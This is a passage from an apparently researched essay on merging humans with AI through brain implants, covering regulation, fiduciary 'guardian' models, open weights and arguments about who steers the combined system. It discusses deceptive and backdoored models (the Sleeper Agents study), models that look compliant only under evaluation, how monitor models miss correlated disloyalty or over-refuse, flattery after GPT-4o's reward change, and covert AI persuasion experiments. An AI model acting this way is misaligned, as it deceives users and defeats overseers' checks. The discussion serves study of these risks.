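A company can also withdraw a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people who had built routines around it had to move to another model.

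Someone with an implant may not be able to switch to another provider. The Argus II was an implant for people blinded by retinal disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor worn on the body, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina, and users saw patterns of light. More than 350 people received one. The maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt.

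Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that Second Sight had ended support for its vision implant without giving users a say. Many kept using the device, knowing that a single fault could end their artificial vision. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke, he found a replacement through his own contacts. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan but could not get the company to tell him whether it was safe with the implant. Users could only keep a device that might fail, hunt for spare parts, or have more surgery to remove it.

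The Argus II had no general AI model, so this case concerns support rather than alignment. But it shows why buying a replacement, the usual remedy for a bad product, is a weak one when part of the product is inside the body. Replacement can also be a weak remedy for psychological reasons. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), a computer scientist at Yale and two neurotechnology policy scholars at Duke, describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. When its maker collapsed and surgeons removed the device, she said it was like "taking away a part of me".

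Advocates of merging hope for this degree of closeness. But the closer the user and the device are, the more the user will put up with before giving it up, so the company has less to fear from a bad update.

Today's implant companies have more money than Second Sight had, but they still have setbacks. Synchron, which had raised $345 million, stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device in November 2026 because of trouble with the lead that joins the electrodes to the implanted electronics. Huxiu reports that Synchron stopped voluntarily and had found no safety problem, but that it was also cutting staff. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews the safety evidence for such devices and finds that long-term monitoring is incomplete. The reported harms Tu lists include the loss of functions that people have come to depend on. Tu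 proposes a safety framework that follows each patient from before the operation until they stop using the device.

### What the law covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell medical implants. Software that learns from new data fit this system poorly, because each significant change could require a new application. Since December 2022 the agency has had explicit legal power to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might plan to retrain a speech decoder on recordings from more users and commit to releasing the result only if the share of wrong words stays below a stated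 limit.

These plans apply to devices that companies want to sell, but Neuralink's device is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA allowed the company in November 2026 to start its first pivotal trial, a study that could later support an application for approval. During a trial, the company needs the FDA's agreement for significant changes to the device and must report certain smaller ones within five working days.

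In both situations the FDA looks at whether the device is safe and does its medical job. For a decoder, that covers most of what matters. If Neuralink sold Grok as part of a medical device, it would have to show that the combination worked safely, including after updates. But if a user opens a chatbot through the implant, as other people do with a mouse, the FDA's review probably doesn't cover the chatbot's goals.

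The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with what an AI system does to its user. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces, and the European Commission's guidelines give the example of a game headset whose AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal information such as bank details.

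The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so regulators don't have to prove what the developer intended. They must still show that the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that prolongs each conversation by five minutes might be allowed. So might an agent that serves its user loyally but harms other people, unless another rule prohibits it.

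Another part of the Act comes closer to alignment by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for these developers includes loss of control over a model among those risks. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. These duties concern the model's tendencies wherever people use it, with or without an implant. But they target large-scale harm and would not guarantee that the model puts a particular user's interests first.

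UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers more than the laws do, including mental privacy, freedom of thought, the use of devices on children and at work, and products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The passages on influence and addiction are relevant to what a system's makers reward it for. But the recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on what governments enact.

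American laws on neural data are binding but narrower. In 2024, California and Colorado added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar changes in 2025. The rules vary by state and mostly cover how companies may collect, use and share recordings. A federal bill, the MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend safeguards. If Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

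A company could comply fully with a data law and still supply a model with bad goals. It could ask for consent, encrypt every recording and share nothing, while its assistant steered users towards the company's products. Data rules do remove some of the means of manipulation, since a model can't use a record of someone's moods to time its suggestions if it never receives that record.

### A duty of loyalty

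Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law and the software to go further. They start from the rules for fiduciaries, people such as lawyers, doctors and trustees who hold power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Clients usually can't check a lawyer's work, so the law gives the lawyer special duties. A person with a brain interface is in an even weaker position, because they can't see how the software interprets their signals, it may act within milliseconds, and some of the signals may come from brain activity they aren't aware of.

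The paper proposes three duties. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare above profit and the interests of third parties, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means designing, testing and monitoring competently, and supporting the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent. The first two duties concern goals, which sets the proposal apart from a privacy law.

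The paper divides the AI into two models to implement the duties in software. A base model decodes the signals and proposes actions, and a guardian model checks each proposed action or data transfer against the fiduciary rules. The guardian can block or redirect a proposal.

One of the paper's examples is a robot arm for a paralysed person. The person's brain shows preparatory activity before they consciously decide to reach for a cup. A system rewarded only for speed might learn to start the movement from that activity, before the person has committed to it. The guardian would allow the software to use these early signals to make the arm more responsive, but not to start a movement. The system would also check periodically whether its readings of the early signals match what the person then consciously does. If the match worsened, it would recalibrate and give priority to the conscious commands.

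Monitoring would continue as the device aged. When electrodes wear out, a model can fill in the missing signals with estimates. This keeps the device useful up to a point, but eventually the software would output intentions the user never had. An outside monitor could watch for when this starts to happen.

The paper drafts an amendment that would make any business handling neural data under California's privacy law a "Fiduciary Data Controller". The business could not use the data against the consumer's interests, and would have to monitor whether any AI agent interpreting the data is aligned with the consumer's welfare. Under a duty of this kind, an injured user could hold the company responsible, and the company would have a reason to train the model well, but the duty does not provide a method for doing so.

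### Who aligns the guardian

The guardian is also a trained model. The paper proposes having ethicists, doctors and lawyers score its decisions in simulated cases, then using the scores to train it with reinforcement learning. It could also learn by observing how human professionals handle sensitive information. A written set of fiduciary rules would serve as a fixed reference, as in Anthropic's work with constitutions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the whole design is "fundamentally an AI alignment problem", and warn that a model may learn to look compliant during evaluation while pursuing something else in use.

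So the guardian can fail in the same ways as the model it watches. It may still be worth having, because judging a proposal can be easier than making one, and a bad action has to get past two models. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If a base model proposes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them disloyal, and the guardian catches 90 per cent of disloyal actions of every kind, one gets through. But if the same company trained both models on the same ratings, the guardian may have learned to approve the kind of disloyalty that the base model learned to propose, and in the worst case all ten get through.

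The guardian will also block harmless actions. If it wrongly stops 2 per cent of the 990 loyal ones, it will make about 20 mistaken refusals a day alongside nine correct ones. A user who finds that two refusals in three are mistaken will soon start overriding them without reading them. The paper recognises this problem, and also that a protective model may overrule choices the user has every right to make. It suggests that the guardian should usually warn instead of blocking, and should pause to ask questions if the user seems confused or under pressure, but both remedies return some of the work to the user.

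Confidentiality is much easier to build into the AI component than loyalty to the user. Ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "never send raw recordings outside the device" without relying on a model's judgement. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program obeys such a rule, but no one can prove in the same way that a suggested reply serves the user's interests, because no one can write down precisely what that means.

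The company also controls the guardian's instructions and weights, so it can change the guardian. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that developers set the limits within which technical safeguards operate and can modify them under financial pressure. OpenAI reports that something similar happened by accident in its GPT-4o update, when a new reward weakened the signal that had been restraining flattery.

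The paper therefore proposes surrounding the guardian with human institutions: outside review boards, enforceable law, changes in corporate governance, and international coordination. It suggests that developers become public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to aims besides profit. The record of the companies in this supply chain suggests that such a charter is weak protection. According to Quartz, xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024.

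Data trusts look more promising. A separate body would hold users' neural data, with duties to them and not to shareholders, and the company could use the data only on the trust's terms. The trust could also hold the guardian's weights and have to approve each update. A company that wanted more engagement could then retrain its own model but not the guardian that checks it. The trust would need people who could tell good updates from bad ones, and those people would be doing alignment work.

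### Running your own model

An advocate of merging might prefer to do without the company. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run these open-weight models. A person could connect an implant to a private copy, write its standing instructions and refuse every update. No one else could then insert political opinions overnight, withdraw the model or read the conversations on a server.

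This gives the owner more control. An owner who depended on a particular model as closely as some people depended on GPT-4o could keep it as long as they had a machine to run it on. In the formula, the owner now chooses s and any later changes to w, but the initial value of w still comes from the developer's training.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. People ran copies on their own computers, where DeepSeek could no longer monitor or update them, and found that the model still avoided certain subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, or repeated the Chinese government's position on them.

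Owners can train such tendencies out. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer these questions directly. Experts listed about 300 censored topics for it, and the company used around 40,000 prompts in the retraining. Open weights made this correction possible; a user of a hosted model could not have done it. But Perplexity had engineers, money and a fair idea of what to look for, since Chinese censorship is well known. A person who doesn't know what a model's training has instilled can't draw up such a list.

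Retraining may also fail to remove a hidden tendency. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples that triggered it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better and hide the behaviour the rest of the time. The researchers had planted the tendency on purpose, as in the other studies of hidden goals, but a new owner still can't assume that retraining a model has removed its hidden tendencies.

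An owner who refuses updates and keeps a frozen copy of the model keeps its faults along with its good qualities, and no one will correct its mistakes or repair newly discovered weaknesses. The owner also still needs the implant's maker. Recordings from a brain change over time, so the user of the Davis implant calibrates his cursor every day, and a private model is useless if the decoder stops working or a lead fails.

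Most people with severe paralysis would need someone else to run the model for them, perhaps a relative, a hospital or a users' cooperative. Any of these might be more trustworthy than a company that profits from users' attention. A cooperative could test several open models, choose one, and pay an engineer to correct it, but it would still have to decide which behaviour to correct and what to reward instead.

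## The reply that human intent steers the combined system

Many advocates of merging reply that the person's intentions govern the whole combined system, no matter who trained the model. They have defended this reply on several grounds since 1960, and some of their arguments are good.

A person steers a system if changing what the person wants changes what the system brings about. A traveller who can ask an AI agent for either the cheapest flight or the quickest, and gets whichever she asks for, is steering it. Now suppose the agent's developer has trained it to favour one airline whenever two flights are nearly equal. Her request still determines whether she gets the cheap flight or the quick one, but the developer's training often determines which airline she flies with. Both are steering the agent, each controlling a different part of the result, and she could truthfully report that it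 did what she asked.

These advocates therefore have to show either that the human's influence covers everything the human would care about or that the model contributes nothing of its own. Evidence that the human steers the combined system is not enough to show either.

### Humans set the goals and machines do the routine work

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would work together very closely. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had some evidence that this would help. In 1957 he kept track of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting the results of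 six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant.

Much of what people now do with AI fits this description. But the division was safe in 1960 partly because computers were so limited. Licklider explained that programmers had to foresee every alternative, and that a program that met an unforeseen one stopped until someone extended it. He gave people the job of filling such gaps and of handling very unlikely situations, which together are often too probable to neglect.

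A trained model doesn't usually stop when the user's instructions leave something out. It does whatever its training has made likely, and the user may never learn that anything was missing. Earlier machines couldn't fill such gaps, so the person had to make those decisions, and that safeguard was lost as machines improved.

The routine work can also influence the goals. Licklider admitted that what he chose to attempt had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on what was clerically feasible. A researcher whose AI is very good at one kind of analysis will probably drift towards questions that suit it. Every tool has some effect like this, and it need not be harmful, but it gives the tool's builder some influence over what the user sets out to do.

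He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He proposed symbiosis for the interim, which might last 10 years or 500. He also described systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely, in which the remaining people mostly did whatever the machines could not. He called these "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis.

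*Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 newsletter essay in favour of merging, updates the division of labour by making each person a chief executive who directs the equivalent of a vast organisation that has expertise in every field, never sleeps and "has no internal politics". Real executives work hard to get staff to pursue the company's aims instead of their own. An organisation without internal politics has already solved that problem, so the essay assumes the alignment it would need to show. It also expects people's AI systems to interact in ways that "may well escape our detailed understanding", which is hard to reconcile with a chief executive in full control.

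The same essay suggests that an AI with enough access to brain data might express a user's desires better than the user can. Someone struggling to start an essay might be grateful for that. But the machine would then be setting part of the goal, and the user could check it only against their own vaguer idea of what they wanted.

### A clever layer that serves an older one

Musk bases his argument on the structure of the brain. In interviews with Lex Fridman, he has described the cortex, the brain's outer part, which does much of the reasoning and planning, as far more intelligent than the older limbic system, which he associates with drives and feelings. Yet in his account, the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives, and an AI could be a third layer that serves both. He told Axios that people's phones, computers and watches already form "a tertiary layer" on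 their cognition.

The argument deserves to be taken seriously because every human brain seems to contain a cleverer system that keeps serving a less clever one, an arrangement that many people who worry about AI assume won't last. People use their considerable intelligence to get fed, stay warm and find a partner. If evolution could produce this, engineers might be able to as well.

To copy the arrangement, they would need to know what keeps the cortex subordinate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an answer in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He thinks most of the brain, including the cortex, starts life untrained and learns from experience. Genes specify the workings of only about 4 per cent of it, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate the body and produce basic drives.

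In his account, simplified here, the cortex produces a thought, such as going to the kitchen for a sandwich. Other learned circuits predict what the thought would lead to, in terms the older circuits can use, such as food or pain. The older circuits combine those predictions with the state of the body, such as hunger, and in effect score the thought. A good score makes the person more likely to act on the thought, and a bad one makes them drop it. When the actual result arrives, the older circuits send back a correction that changes the connections in the learning part of the brain, so that its later thoughts and predictions score better.

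The older circuits can direct the cortex without understanding its plans, because they keep training it throughout life with signals from the person's own body. Byrnes draws the boundary differently from Musk, counting much of the limbic system as part of the brain's learning system, and many neuroscientists reject the idea of neatly stacked layers. Musk's point holds despite both corrections, because a small, simple part of the brain still directs a large, clever part.

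The analogy does not fit the products companies are building, though. For an AI layer to serve a person as the cortex serves the hypothalamus, the person would have to train it, but SpaceXAI trains Grok. A Neuralink user who connects to Grok gets something like a second cortex that developed under someone else's hypothalamus and was attached to theirs in adulthood. A faster link would not change who had trained it.

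Even within one brain, training gives one part only partial control over another. People use contraception, go on hunger strike and refuse drugs they know they would enjoy. Others take drugs that act directly on the brain's reward circuits, which produces reward without any of the things those circuits evolved to promote. Most people are glad they can overrule their hunger, but if an AI layer related to a person as the cortex relates to hunger, the AI would sometimes overrule the person's own wishes.

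### "The AI would be me"

In the essay that niplav quotes, Tim Urban argues that Musk's third layer would be part of the self. He points out that people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Likewise, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would think "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an argument with oneself. Urban admits that for a long time he could only picture a voice in his head, before concluding that the AI would be him, "Fully". If he is right, the question of whether the human or the AI is steering has no clear meaning, because there is only one agent.

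Philosophers have defended something similar. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. In their view, it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside his skull, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he reads in it.

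Suppose the extended-mind view is right, and a sufficiently close AI model could also be part of someone's mind. Now imagine that a stranger replaces the museum's address in Otto's notebook with the address of a bar. Otto goes to the bar, as the stranger wanted, even though the notebook is as much a part of his mind as it was before. The extended-mind view gives a reason to regard the forgery as a more serious wrong, perhaps closer to assault than to vandalism, but the address is still incorrect.

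People say "I" even about parts of themselves that they would like to change. A smoker says "I want a cigarette", but that doesn't mean the craving serves the smoker's interests. niplav adds that hunger is a poor comparison because the limbic system is not an optimiser that is smarter than the cortex and has different goals. People's success in living with a limbic system is therefore little evidence that they could live with an AI that is.

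But calling the AI "me" could change how the person behaves, perhaps for the worse. Otto can safely trust his notebook without checking it because he wrote the entries himself. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that the person had consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, though they were less sure of this condition. A language model would fail it, since no user has reviewed what training put into the weights. A user who stops checking the model's suggestions because they feel like their own thoughts gives up the best chance of catching a bad one.

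Urban could fairly answer that people check their own thoughts, and that the inner debate he describes is such a check. The check works if the AI's contribution feels like the other side of an argument, but users may never debate a suggestion that feels like their own idea. Clark, who is broadly hopeful about AI tools in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), thinks people will have to get better at judging what to trust and when.

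### Directing every step

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal for speeding up alignment research, takes the goals of the AI component more seriously than other versions of the reply. It warns that an AI agent brings its own preferences into its user's thinking, and that these preferences are nearly always opaque. It therefore proposes that the person work instead with a base model, which has been pretrained but not further trained on ratings and tasks. According to the post, such a model only predicts text and has no overall preferences directing its output towards some end. The person supplies the preferences, so "the human is the only one steering".

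The post's main example is Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations, and the user cuts off the ones that go astray and extends the ones that fit. The longer-term vision, labeled extremely speculative, is a "neocortex prosthesis". Developers would tune a model to each person and feed it EEG signals along with text, until directing it felt like using one's own imagination.

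Choosing among several continuations can get users their own side much more often, even when the model is slanted against it. Suppose only one in five of a model's continuations takes the user's side on some question. A user who always accepts the first continuation gets their own side 20 per cent of the time. If they see four at a time and choose a favourable one whenever there is one, the figure rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. With ten continuations it is 89 per cent. With a neutral model, half of whose continuations take the user's side, four continuations are enough to reach 94 per cent.

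Directing each step therefore does a lot to correct a slant, but it requires the user to read more. It can't correct everything, because the user can't select what the model never writes. They could write the missing passage themselves, but only if they realized something was missing.

This makes "the only one steering" too strong. A commenter on the post similarly argued that the claim holds only under certain conditions, since steering also happens within each stretch of text the model produces. A base model can write as a character who pursues goals, although its builders trained it only to predict text. The model's dispositions still affect the joint result, even if they don't add up to a single consistent aim.

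*Cyborgism* also explains why its arrangement would be hard to maintain. The post compares AI tools to a missile. An engineer can improve a missile's shape and the way people aim it, but nobody can predict the wind perfectly. Letting the missile correct its own course makes it much more accurate, but also gives it a little control over where it goes. Most ways of making an AI tool more useful also give the tool some control. In addition, anyone who directs a model for months leaves a record of their choices, and the post predicts that people will find it "really tempting" to use such records to automate the person's role.

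The proposal to make a coupled system safer by choosing an AI component with weaker goals is sensible. But the safety of the pair would still depend on how developers trained that component, which is the point of the objection to merging. The proposal also excludes the systems companies are now connecting to implants, because Grok and other commercial assistants have gone through the later training it is meant to avoid.

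Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would keep people involved even when the AI is a capable agent. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he says he would like planning to work less like image generators that take a single prompt and more like drawing tools that let an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. One design he cites splits an AI's work into making plans, carrying them out and interpreting information from the world, with feedback from a variety of people between the parts. Brain-computer interfaces would cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. He argues that if people give feedback at every stage of a decision, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something "totally unaligned with humanity's values on its own".

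Buterin (2026) makes the idea more practical in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*. He wants AI to be like a bicycle for the mind rather than a car whose passenger falls asleep. An agent could do some things alone, but for others it would need confirmation from the user and perhaps also from an independent model. Users could also redirect the AI while it worked.

This is good advice for anyone who connects an agent to an implant, as long as ordinary software enforces the limits. Buterin's larger claim about feedback at every step is harder to defend, because people still decide slowly even when the machine responds in milliseconds. If an agent makes 1,000 choices an hour and a person needs ten seconds to review each one, an hour of the agent's work takes nearly three hours to supervise.

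In practice the user would see a summary, or only the choices that seemed important. If the AI component decides what to show, its own tendencies affect what the user can steer. Fixed rules, such as showing every payment above a certain sum, avoid this problem but catch only the cases their designers thought of.

### Treating the pair as one mind

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) reject the assumption, shared by the replies so far, that a person with settled intentions directs a machine. They argue that constraining AI from outside cannot achieve safety, because AI already takes part in how people direct their attention, form beliefs and make decisions. In their view, alignment has to come from designing the person and the AI as one system. People would keep responsibility for goals, values and judgements about context, while AI would contribute pattern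 recognition and rapid calculation. Each would keep the other within limits, an arrangement the paper calls co-regulation.

Part of the case relies on a theory that other researchers have named System 0. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 0 would be the work that AI does before either begins, as when a recommendation system decides what someone will see. If the AI has already directed a person's attention, that person will have trouble supervising it. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that people cannot always take back control, as older advice on supervising automation assumes, because that assumption does not hold if the tool changes the strategies they would use to supervise it.

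This may well be right, but it weakens the reply it was meant to improve. If AI helps form a person's intentions, those intentions can't be an independent check on the AI. Co-regulation also needs a suitable AI. The paper recommends systems that show where their information comes from, signal uncertainty and prompt users to verify claims when the stakes are high. Developers would have to train a model to do these things honestly. A model with a different goal could signal confidence whenever that served its goal.

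There is also the problem of telling whether co-regulation is working. The paper suggests measuring how closely a pair is coupled by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's. In the notation of Shannon's measure, this is

I(H; A) = U(H) − U(H|A)

where H is the person's decision, A is the AI's, and U is uncertainty in bits. It is the amount of uncertainty about one decision that disappears for someone who learns the other.

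Suppose a person and an AI make a long series of yes-or-no decisions together, half of them yes. The mutual information is one bit per decision whether the AI always adopts the person's decision or the person always approves the AI's. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it measures how closely the two agree but not which of them leads.

The paper instead proposes measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is a better measure, but people can agree with an AI simply because it is right, and frequent disagreement doesn't prove good judgement. The paper cites research that distinguishes relying on AI too often or too rarely from relying on it in the wrong cases. If an AI is right half the time, a person who accepts half its suggestions is accepting the right number, but might have chosen the wrong ones.

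Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that conclusions drawn mainly from chatbots may not hold for agents that work over long periods. An experimenter can test whether the human or the AI leads by changing one and watching how the other responds. Several teams have done this by secretly giving an AI an opinion.

### Whether the person's intent stays their own

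*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. People who wrote with the assistant produced posts that leaned towards its side, and their answers to a later survey about their own opinions leaned the same way.

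Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with a study of about 2,500 people on other social issues. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing influenced them more than similar points presented as fixed text.

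What people in these experiments wanted to say by the end depended partly on which assistant they had used, even though they could reject any suggestion and write something else. An observer would have said that the human was in charge. The effects are averages, and because the surveys came soon after the writing, the studies don't show how long the change lasted.

Influence can also pass from people to an AI and back. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025), in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, asked people whether the faces in a group looked sadder or happier on average. People answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw the AI's answers, their judgements became more biased towards "sad". A model that learned from one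 user could similarly pick up a slight habit and pass it back in a stronger form, without anyone intending it.

The best long-running test found little sign that an AI in constant contact with someone would gradually replace that person's opinions with its own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. By comparison, an AI that closed 1 per cent of the remaining gap between its views and a person's each day would close 43 per cent of the original gap in eight weeks and 97 per cent in a year. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

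This result supports the hope that human intent can stay independent, since people seem able to use a politically slanted system for weeks without adopting its views. The result also suggests that an AI persuades people mostly when it discusses a subject with them directly, and they can see that happening and decide how to respond.

The result doesn't refute the writing experiments, because the two kinds of study put people in different positions. The writers were composing their own statements on the subject the assistant was biased about. The chatbot's users were busy with other things and met its arguments only when the policy came up. Someone who speaks through an implant and picks from suggested replies is more like the writers, since the software offers words for what they are trying to say. They may also have no firm view on many of the choices involved, such as how warmly to answer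 a neighbour or which shop to order from. Nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment on preferences like those, or on people who rely on an AI for most of their conversation.

### Whether users can tell their own actions from the software's

Users might still protect themselves if they could feel when the software was acting for them. The feeling of having caused an action, which psychologists call the sense of agency, seems to depend partly on comparing what we meant to do with what we then see and feel.

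Evans and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, using healthy volunteers and a non-surgical interface. The researchers sometimes made what the volunteers saw differ from what the decoder had read in their brain activity. This usually made people feel less in control. But when the software corrected an action that they were controlling badly, they could credit themselves with the correction and feel strongly in control. A bigger correction could even strengthen the feeling.

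*Sense of Agency for Intracortical Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Serino et al., 2022) describes experiments with a paralysed man who had an implant in his motor cortex. The device decoded the movement he intended and stimulated his muscles to produce it. The researchers sometimes made what he saw or felt conflict with the decoded command, and this affected whether he felt that the movement was his own. His motor cortex carried signals related to that feeling, and those signals affected how well the device worked.

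Together these studies suggest that people can often sense when software does something they didn't want, but are much worse at noticing when it helps them get what they wanted. With a cursor, unnoticed help is harmless and probably even pleasant. The studies are small and concern simple actions, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that write messages or spend money.

They do point to a difficulty, though, because people can feel a conflict only when a result goes against something they intended. The traveller who asked for a cheap flight had no intention about the airline, so the developer's preference created no conflict for her to notice. The more a user leaves open, the less they can learn from their sense of agency about who filled it in. A written record of what the decoder read and what the assistant added would be a better guide than the feeling of being in control.

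### Whether the human part would last

Some critics of merging think the human contribution would soon become too small to matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects computers to have far more processing power than the brain. He argues that the biological part of a hybrid would then be insignificant beside the electronic part, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil's concession about hybrid minds rests on the same argument.

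As it stands, the argument is flawed because one part of a system can do little of the processing and still control the rest. A thermostat does almost none of the work of heating a building, yet it sets the temperature. If Byrnes is right, about 4 per cent of the brain trains most of the rest. A small human part could similarly direct an enormous machine if engineers had built the machine to respond to it reliably. De Garis's conclusion is much more plausible for a machine with its own goals.

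Competition is a more serious threat. Imagine a project that needs ten hours of work from an AI and one hour of decisions from a person. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the project takes two hours, and the person accounts for half of that time. If it becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 1.1 hours, and the person accounts for 91 per cent. A rival who leaves the person out finishes in six minutes, one eleventh of the time. Cutting the person's time to six minutes would nearly close the gap, but the person would have to decide much less or think much less about each decision. niplav adds that a person may slow the system down because its increasingly alien ideas need translating into human concepts.

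Rob Wiblin put this objection to Buterin in a July 2024 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. He thought the pressures that push companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human. He also doubted that brain interfaces would mature before dangerous AI arrived.

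Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify. Success in the human world often depends on politics, which involves bluffing, signalling and detecting lies, and people have evolved to be good at it. He also pointed out that developers train AI on huge amounts of human-made text and video, so in a sense they are already building the aeroplane around a bird.

Buterin's first answer gives people a role as long as they remain better at politics than the AI. Chess shows how such an advantage can end. In the mid-2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the best programs playing alone, but programs have since become so strong that human help rarely improves their moves. Chess has a precisely defined goal, so Buterin could reply that politics will take longer. His second answer shows that AI developers need what people have written and recorded, but they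 can use it without a living person in the system.

In the same interview, he conceded that even if people are useful in the short term, competition might eventually select against consciousness. He also said it was a real fear that competition could lead to the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about an economy of uploaded minds.

He argued that if AI stays separate from people and any competition remains, the winners will be those who hand all their decisions to the machines, and he gave this as a reason to prefer merging. But the same reasoning applies among people who have merged, since those who let the AI component decide would outcompete those who insisted on deciding for themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar speculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people might hand over many of their skills to external modules, and that people who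 accepted modules that changed their values could outcompete uploaded minds that refused them.

Wiblin thought that the human would stay only if someone could ban AI systems without a human in them, which he called "a heavy lift". Narrower rules are more realistic. Many countries already require a doctor to sign a prescription or a judge to pass a sentence, even where software could do it faster. Such rules can keep people in particular decisions without stopping all competition, but they are less effective at making sure those people think about what they sign.

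Competitive pressure to remove the human also varies with the purpose of the system. A trading firm can remove its traders and still make money. The man who speaks through the Davis implant is not at risk of being removed, because the system exists to let him talk to people.

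## Training the AI on the user's own brain signals

The objection to merging would be much weaker if the AI component learned its goals from the person it was joined to. Normally the company that trains a model decides what to reward. With a brain-computer interface, the user's reactions could serve as the reward, and training would keep shifting the model's goals towards the user's. Theorists have worked out how an AI might learn a person's goals, and engineers have trained simple robots on brain signals.

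### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the theory in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on θ, a set of numbers that represents what the human wants, and only the human knows θ. The robot has to work out how to help by watching what the human does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

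The robot starts with a prior over the possible goals and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

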